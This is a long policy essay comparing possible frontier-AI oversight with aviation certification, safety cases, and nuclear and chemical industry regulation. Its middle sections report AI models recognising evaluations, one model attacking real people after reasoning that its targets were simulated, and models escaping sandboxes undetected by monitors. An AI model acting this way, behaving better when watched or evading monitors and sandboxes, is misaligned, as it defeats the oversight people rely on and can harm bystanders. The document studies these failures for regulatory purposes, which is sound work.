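On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly while the crew searched the manual for a solution. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157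 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and dozens of other countries followed. The United States waited until 13 March, after Boeing's chief executive appealed directly to President Trump to keep it flying. The FAA did not clear the MAX to return until November 2020. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator. The law Congress passed that December tightens the rules on delegation and requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command.

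Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) argues from Boeing's example that AI companies will also take dangerous shortcuts under commercial pressure unless the law stops them. It says that Boeing pleaded guilty to fraud, but Boeing had only agreed to do so. A judge rejected the deal in December 2024, and the court dismissed the case in November 2025. The comparison with AI also omits that Boeing already had a regulator with the power to stop it, so Boeing's example is evidence about weak oversight as well as about companies that police themselves.

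The quiet years before the first crash are weak evidence of trust, because people who relied on the FAA would have behaved the same way as people who had never thought about it. After the crashes, people who had never heard of delegation could read about it in the newspapers. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that 40% of regular flyers in a Boeing survey were unwilling to fly on the MAX. But US airlines carried more passengers that year than in any previous year.

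The loss of a panel over Oregon in January 2024 is the strongest evidence that trust matters. Nobody died, so deaths cannot explain the months of national coverage. Flying was no less familiar than before, and the airline had not been boasting about safety. But Boeing had lost much of its reputation, and people treated four missing bolts as a sign that it had not changed. The travel search site Kayak said use of its filter for avoiding the MAX rose fifteenfold.

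Changes in trust in the FAA are harder to measure. AP-NORC's figure of 62% comes from that same month, after both crashes and the loss of the panel, so it doesn't show how much higher confidence was before 2018. It does show that most Americans still had at least moderate confidence in the agencies after all three events. This trust may be hard to destroy, or respondents may have been thinking of their own uneventful flights.

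### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped flights from taking off across the United States. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, communications became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. According to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026), the ground stop was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the longest since then.

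The cause was a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's communications network, was installing it as part of a move from copper wire to optical fibre. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee that technicians had tried to install the router in October and failed. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

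Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, gave senators a slightly different account the next day. Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports that he blamed the way L3Harris had configured the router, while the company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy admitted his department's oversight of contractors was "not to the level we should have" and said it was hard to find people with the necessary skills. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. In 2009, a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, had misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

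The ground stop was a safety measure and nobody died, but it led to two congressional hearings within three weeks. People noticed it because they could not get home, a reason that none of the four explanations predicts very well. The FAA's role was also unusual because it runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines. It was therefore supervising a contractor to its own service, with no outside regulator in between.

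Some people quickly blamed AI. Only days earlier, the FAA had begun a national rollout of an AI tool for planning air routes, and banks and other companies also had failures that month. Duffy said AI was not responsible, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. But Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested on Fox News that AI was behind the outages. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, reports that Mullin's source was "one guy in the tech industry", whom he did not name.

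Greenwood (2026), in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, predicts that huge numbers of people will keep blaming AI whatever investigators find, because technology companies have spent years describing AI as immensely powerful and dangerous. The public was at least uneasy. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,623 US citizens between 20 and 23 November, two-thirds thought that major technology outages had been more frequent than usual, and 65% were worried about major cyberattacks (YouGov, *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often*, 2026).

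Slovic's account of unfamiliar hazards fits the episode better than trust in regulators does. A badly installed router is an ordinary fault, but AI was a more alarming explanation for something few people understood. AI companies may therefore be suspected of causing failures that have nothing to do with them, and a regulator of frontier models could do little about that.

### How much of the quiet comes from trust

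Trust in regulators probably explains only a small part of why aviation safety regulation usually gets little public attention. Few people follow the inspection of lifts, bridges or gas pipes either, and most could not name the authority responsible. Technical safety work is dull to outsiders, so public indifference needs no special explanation. Frontier AI is the unusual case, as it is new and frightening, it involves enormous sums of money, and there is no agreement on who should make decisions about it.

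Trust seems to matter more after something goes wrong. People who trust an institution may accept its explanation and lose interest, while people who distrust it look for further failures, as they did with Boeing in 2024. A trusted AI regulator could therefore shorten a scandal even if it did not prevent one. But a new agency would have to earn that trust, and it would start at a disadvantage under a president whom half the country distrusts.

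Regulation may also reduce attention even if nobody trusts the regulator. When the FAA settles a dispute over a rudder by applying a published rule, reporters have no public fight to cover. A similar rule for AI would give a chief executive and a worried employee less to fight about in public. But it could also move the fight to the regulator, especially while the tests remain uncertain and each decision affects billions of dollars.

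Better evidence would come from asking the same people repeatedly how closely they follow the safety of a technology, how dangerous they think it is and how much they trust its overseers. Researchers could then see whether attention falls after trust rises, or whether both change in response to the news. Illinois's compulsory audits of frontier AI companies begin in 2028, so researchers could compare opinion before and after by starting a survey in 2027 in Illinois and a state without such a law. National news would reach both states, but if attention fell no more in Illinois than in the other state, the idea that inspections calm the public would be much less plausible.

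## Can an AI model be certified the way an airliner is?

An authority would need grounds to block an AI model. The FAA's guidance for airliners allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, but nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by testing, so aviation also relies on other evidence. AI companies may be unable to produce similar evidence.

### What a clean test record proves

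Suppose a product fails with probability p on each trial and passes n independent trials in a row. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time, because they can rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A product that passes 300 trials could therefore still fail as often as once in 100.

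The formula also works for hours of operation. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one. A fleet of 2,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 500 years to fly that many. The world's airlines together fly about 77 million hours a year and would take 39 years. Flight tests before certification last only a few thousand hours. Flying 5,000 hours without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about one catastrophe per 1,700 hours.

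Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but this was weak evidence of its safety because the fleet made only about 90,000 flights in that time. The true rate could have been as high as one fatal crash in 30,000 flights. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris after debris burst a tyre, and 113 people died. Earlier near misses had been a better guide to the danger than the absence of crashes. French investigators found 57 previous cases of burst or deflated tyres, a few of which had led to punctured fuel tanks.

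Suppose an AI model passes 10,000 tests and customers then use it 100 million times. The tests rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000, so there could still be as many as 30,000 failures in use. A model that failed once in 100,000 uses would have a 90% chance of passing every test, and would then fail about 1,000 times. That might be tolerable if the failures were wrong train times, but not if they were working instructions for a nerve agent. To limit the expected number of failures to one in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

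AI companies can at least run many copies of a model at once, which makes millions of short tests possible. They can also use statistics to predict failures across more questions than they test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest questions. Their method could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

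The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, so more tests help only if they resemble real use. Aviation has this problem too. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled both engines of a US Airways jet over New York. The geese weighed about twice as much as the heaviest bird in the engines' certification tests.

### Downer's explanation of aviation safety

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, asked how airliners can be so reliable when nobody could have proved it in advance. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that failure calculations depend on judgements that no one can verify to one part in a billion, such as whether a test resembles flight or whether two backup systems fail independently. Some accidents therefore happen because engineers reasonably believed something false. In 1988 a section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines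 737 over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the pressure safely, but many small cracks had joined up. The NTSB blamed the airline for not finding the cracks, so better maintenance might have prevented the accident even though the engineers were wrong about how the fuselage would fail.

Downer argues that aircraft manufacturers have learned from a long history of failures. They change designs slowly, so an old airliner's record is good evidence about its successor. Airliners also fly so much that hidden weaknesses come to light, and investigators can trace the causes. Nuclear reactors provide much less experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, or 175 million hours. Airlines fly that many hours in a little over two years.

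Regulators also judge the people who build the aircraft. In his 2010 paper *Trust and Technology*, Downer argued that FAA officials cannot check every technical judgement behind a new design, so they assess whether the engineers making those judgements are competent and honest. He sees delegation to company engineers as a result of this limit, as well as a way to save money.

Downer concludes that other dangerous technologies cannot become as reliable as airliners by copying aviation's rules. A new type of reactor may have equally impressive calculations behind it, but it lacks the decades of service and accidents that allowed aviation to correct its mistakes.

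One objection is that aviation has survived some large changes in design. Airbus introduced computer-controlled flight on the A320 in 1988, and Boeing built about half of the 787, by weight, from composite materials. Boeing had calculated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times the estimate. That supports Downer's distrust of such figures, but nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the battery system. A regulator can manage with a bad estimate if the first failures are survivable and it acts on them quickly.

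Downer may also undervalue engineering knowledge. Engineers know how metal fatigues, how hydraulic fluid behaves and how often particular parts break. They can combine this knowledge to estimate the probability of failure, if only roughly, so they don't have to rely solely on testing the whole aircraft. This objection works well for aircraft and reactors but less well for AI, because researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a trained model will do.

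The 737 MAX is evidence against the idea that regulators can rely on judging a company's people. Boeing had built its reputation on decades of good aircraft, and FAA officials kept accepting its engineers' findings after commercial pressure had begun to affect those findings. An AI regulator that relied on similar judgments would need current evidence of how a company makes decisions, because the managers responsible for its good record may have left.

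### What is different about AI

The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of the tasks were hard enough. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on evaluators generally.

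Evidence about earlier versions of a model can remain useful even when releases are frequent. A small update may behave much like the previous version, as a new airliner resembles the old one, and a popular model can accumulate millions of uses within days. But a long record of harmless conversations provides little evidence about a new ability to break into computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

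Certification also assumes that the product stays as it was during testing. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally train a model, freeze it, test it and release it. A model that kept learning from its users could drift from the version that passed. The FAA has the same concern about AI in aircraft, and its 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

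An airliner has a narrow purpose. Its certificate covers stated weights, speeds and altitudes, and its pilots have trained on that type. A general-purpose model responds to almost any request, and customers connect it to email accounts, databases and software that its developer has never seen. A regulator could certify a model for one job, such as answering questions about train times, but the main concern about frontier models is what they can do outside any particular job.

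Engineers also cannot trace every part of a model to a requirement, as they can with flight-control software, because a model's billions of weights are learned rather than written to meet specific requirements. Anthropic has written down how it wants Claude to behave, but engineers cannot tell from that description which weights produce the behavior or whether they always will.

People also attack AI models deliberately. Failure rates are useful when failures are accidental, but someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can use it every time and share it with others. When the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's first report on AI trends, it said that the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time testers needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That greatly improves protection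 against casual misuse, but a determined attacker can spend several hours. Aviation deals with bombers and hijackers mainly through security, not by estimating how rarely they will succeed.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because test scenarios often look artificial. If the model behaves better when it detects a likely test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

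On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In one pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is or acting differently, so the 96% figure does not mean 96% of the results are wrong.

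Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer cheema, examines the company's audit of Mythos 5.2. The audit used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

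A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

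Regulators could respond as they did to Volkswagen, by checking what happens in ordinary use. AI companies already do some of this. According to AISI, they typically use one AI model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. But these monitors may become less reliable as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for the monitors to review. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

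AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

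Despite these results, AISI still recommends monitoring, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

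### Risk thresholds

If nobody can measure a model's failure rate, a regulator might start with how much risk society will accept. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For a member of the public, for example, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares such limits with those AI companies and legislators already use. The researchers would use computing power only to select models for closer study. A model's abilities are a better guide to danger, and testers can measure them to some extent. People care about risk itself, but estimates of it are very unreliable. The researchers therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, working out which abilities would push the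 risk above it, and then testing models for those abilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government accepts an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model will enable a biological attack, and analysts think that 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. No experiment with volunteers could detect an effect that small, so the analysts would have to judge which laboratory skills might produce it. The permitted increase would be ten times larger if there were 2 groups, and ten times smaller if there were 200.

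A risk threshold is useful even if the risk estimate is poor. A company that has to state the risk it accepts cannot quietly change its standard after seeing the results, and outsiders can challenge its assumptions. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds.

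### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear sites and chemical works had similar documents before the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which made the method famous and led Britain to require safety cases offshore.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump when another failed. Gas escaped and exploded, and two neighbouring platforms continued to pump oil towards the fire. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the operator had not followed its own system for handing over maintenance work and that government inspections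 had been superficial.

Cullen's 1990 report recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An operator then had to explain why its precautions were enough for that particular platform, and could no longer defend itself by listing the rules it had followed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same method for AI models. A safety case needs an objective, a scope that states where the argument applies, arguments that the system meets the objective, and evidence for them. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The method suits AI because it does not prescribe particular tests, which might soon be out of date. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability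 that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. Proving that from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer has to rely mostly on argument.

In an invented safety case, staff at an AI company use a model for a million programming tasks a year inside a sandbox. The objective is for the model to escape unnoticed no more than once in 100 years.

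| Claim | Evidence | Highest rate the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to escape | No attempts in 30,000 test tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| The sandbox stops nearly every attempt | None of 300 staged attempts succeeded | 1 in 100 attempts |
| The monitor notices nearly every escape | It caught all of 300 staged escapes | 1 in 100 escapes |

Multiplying these rates gives

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.01 escapes a year

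which just meets the objective. The weakest step is the claim that the model rarely tries to escape, because it assumes that the model behaves at work as it does in tests. If the model recognised the tests and tried to escape ten times as often in real work as the evidence allows, the expected rate would be one unnoticed escape every ten years. The other claims have a related weakness, since a staged attempt shows what the sandbox can withstand only if the model tries as hard as it can.

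The multiplication also assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. A model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be capable enough to evade the monitor. If the two together worked only as well as the weakest setup in AISI's experiment, where 45% of attempts succeeded unnoticed, 100 attempts a year would lead to 45 unnoticed escapes. A real company would use stronger defences, but it would have to test them together.

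Safety cases have failed in aviation too. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after its contractors had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work was seriously incompetent, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe. The safety case left some 40% of the hazards open. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can create false confidence and that little direct evidence shows they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

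### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a safety case for frontier models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models' own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's much longer report that month raised its estimate of the risk from such misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

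The misalignment argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser flaws. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have a severe general flaw. The argument therefore depends heavily on there being no such flaw, and some of the evidence for that comes from tests that models may recognise as tests. The company lists this among the limitations.

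From this, outside experts at METR concluded in October that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A certifying official would find this hard to use because the reviewers accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason for low risk with each new model.

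The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November work on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The greater access improved the review, but the redactions kept outsiders from checking much of its reasoning.

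### Which parts of certification AI could adopt now

Security rules could carry over immediately, whoever ran the inspections. An inspector doesn't need to understand how a model thinks to check who has access to its weights, whether a test environment is cut off from the internet and whether staff can stop the model quickly. A check of network connections before testing might have caught the contractor's mistake that let Anthropic's models reach the internet.

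Aviation's approach to documentation would also work well for AI models. An aviation authority has to confirm that each new aircraft matches the approved design, whereas a computer can confirm in moments that a released model is identical to the one testers examined. Companies would also have to record the model's instructions, tools and safeguards, since changing these can change what it does.

Process audits could find ordinary lapses. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in an automatic filter related to chemical and biological weapons. A routine check that every filter was running might have found it much sooner. METR has shown that outsiders can examine several companies in the same way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk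 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Investigating incidents may even be easier for AI than for aircraft. AISI could rerun Mythos 5 in copies of the July incident and vary the details, whereas air accident investigators cannot put the same crew back into the same emergency hundreds of times. But AISI was investigating a failure in its own evaluation, so it lacked the NTSB's independence. A legal duty to preserve records and report near misses would give an independent investigator the material to rerun incidents in this way.

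Aviation's certified failure rates do not carry over to AI models, and neither does its practice of tracing each behaviour to a written requirement. A long-lasting approval would also make little sense for a model that will be out of date within a year. An authority could still refuse a release because the model had shown a dangerous ability, its security was poor or its safety case had an obvious gap. Otherwise, it could approve a named version for stated uses, with stated safeguards, and require a new review when any of these changed. It should not describe that approval as proof that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

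## What made oversight work or fail in nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and medicines

An authority with good reason to refuse an AI model might still allow it, because it could not see enough of the company's work or did not want to cost the company money. Overseers in other hazardous industries have made both mistakes. Nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and medicines have had quite different kinds of oversight, and researchers or official inquiries have measured at least part of the result in each.

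### Three Mile Island and resident inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling because another instrument seemed to show too much water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in almost all the radioactive material.

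Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, had made the same mistake in September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was not damaged, because they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes and it was running at only 9% power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the error could be much more serious at another plant, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

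Before the accident, federal inspectors worked mainly from regional offices, spent about a quarter of their time at plants and relied heavily on what the owners told them. In 1974, the government began a trial of stationing inspectors at or near plants. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, 20 inspectors were in place in 1978, and the accident sped up the programme enough that every operating plant had an inspector by 1981.

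Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident NRC inspectors. They read the control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees' safety concerns. The NRC reassigns them after at most seven years and discourages them from socialising with plant staff. They are the closest precedent for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has allowed into the company, but a nuclear plant's operator cannot remove its inspectors.

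### The industry's own inspector

The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most of INPO's board members are utility chief executives, and the utilities' dues pay for its budget of about $110 million a year.

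The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, examines INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, an INPO inspection team had about 20 members, a third of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from the industry. They spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator. Nobody from the plant's own company could join as a visiting inspector.

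INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. About 40% of plants received a 1, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites. The industry's mutual insurer charges less when INPO's grades are good. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

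Federal law also makes the companies share the cost of harm to the public. According to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, each reactor site carried $450 million of private insurance in the early 2020s. If an accident cost more than that, every reactor owner in the country, whatever its own safety record, would have to pay up to $131 million per reactor, for a maximum of about $12.45 billion across 95 reactors.

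INPO's influence was evident at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had slept on duty. From 1984, INPO reported serious problems there and kept pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix them, but it was the NRC that eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could criticise the executives more bluntly than a regulator might.

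All this happens with almost no public attention. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, although it makes sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules. The pressure on a badly run plant comes from a few dozen executives who understand the business and could suffer from the plant's mistakes. But outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient.

The industry's record improved greatly in INPO's first two decades. *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.3 per plant for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 to almost none in 1997. Workplace accident rates fell by nearly 80%. Performance has stayed high since, though shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Tenth National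 Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules and put inspectors in the plants during the same years. Profit mattered as well. From the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved and electricity output rose after the sales.

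A reactor that has shut down earns nothing, so its owner has a strong commercial reason to prevent faults. INPO's Jeff Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI companies have a weaker incentive of this kind, because a model that can help someone write a computer virus still works for every other customer.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's pressurised water.

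Both overseers had failed. INPO's evaluations had not prevented the corrosion. The NRC's resident inspectors knew that acid was leaking but did not recognise how serious it was. In late 2001 the NRC's staff, worried about cracked nozzles at plants of this type, drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned refuelling stop in the spring, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

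The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, but the two-year shutdown cost the company around $600 million. Even the prospect of losing production had not made managers look under the acid deposits. In 2003, INPO began a programme of special visits to check for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

Oversight of American reactors is changing again. In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed cuts that could reduce direct inspection by 38%, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The agency adopted a leaner system in March but kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It has also decided to let plant owners run the mock attacks that test their guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) blames political interference.

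The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified some of the changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process far more intrusive than the NRC's. But INPO may not reach new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Others said they might join later, and most have yet to run a plant. Still, their hesitation suggests that voluntary inspection depends on members who already believe that one company's accident could ruin them all, which an AI start-up trying to overtake the leaders might not believe.

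### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas, which killed several thousand people within days and injured hundreds of thousands. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical manufacturers everywhere.

The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985 and that the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and running plants safely. At first the companies assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that did not comply, but the Oil Spill Commission cites research suggesting that peer pressure at industry meetings did more than this threat to make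 members comply.

Pollution data give reason to doubt how much peer pressure achieved. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the level expected for a facility of that size and type. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

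Members had chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways that also affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by using factors that predicted membership but should not have affected pollution directly. In their sample of more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, plants whose owners had joined emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled roughly four years of that decline.

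The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in a companion study, also from 2013. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. The two findings are compatible, because an explosion stops production and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas extra pollution mostly harms the neighbours and saves the company money. The voluntary programme seems to have worked where companies themselves suffered much of the harm from failure.

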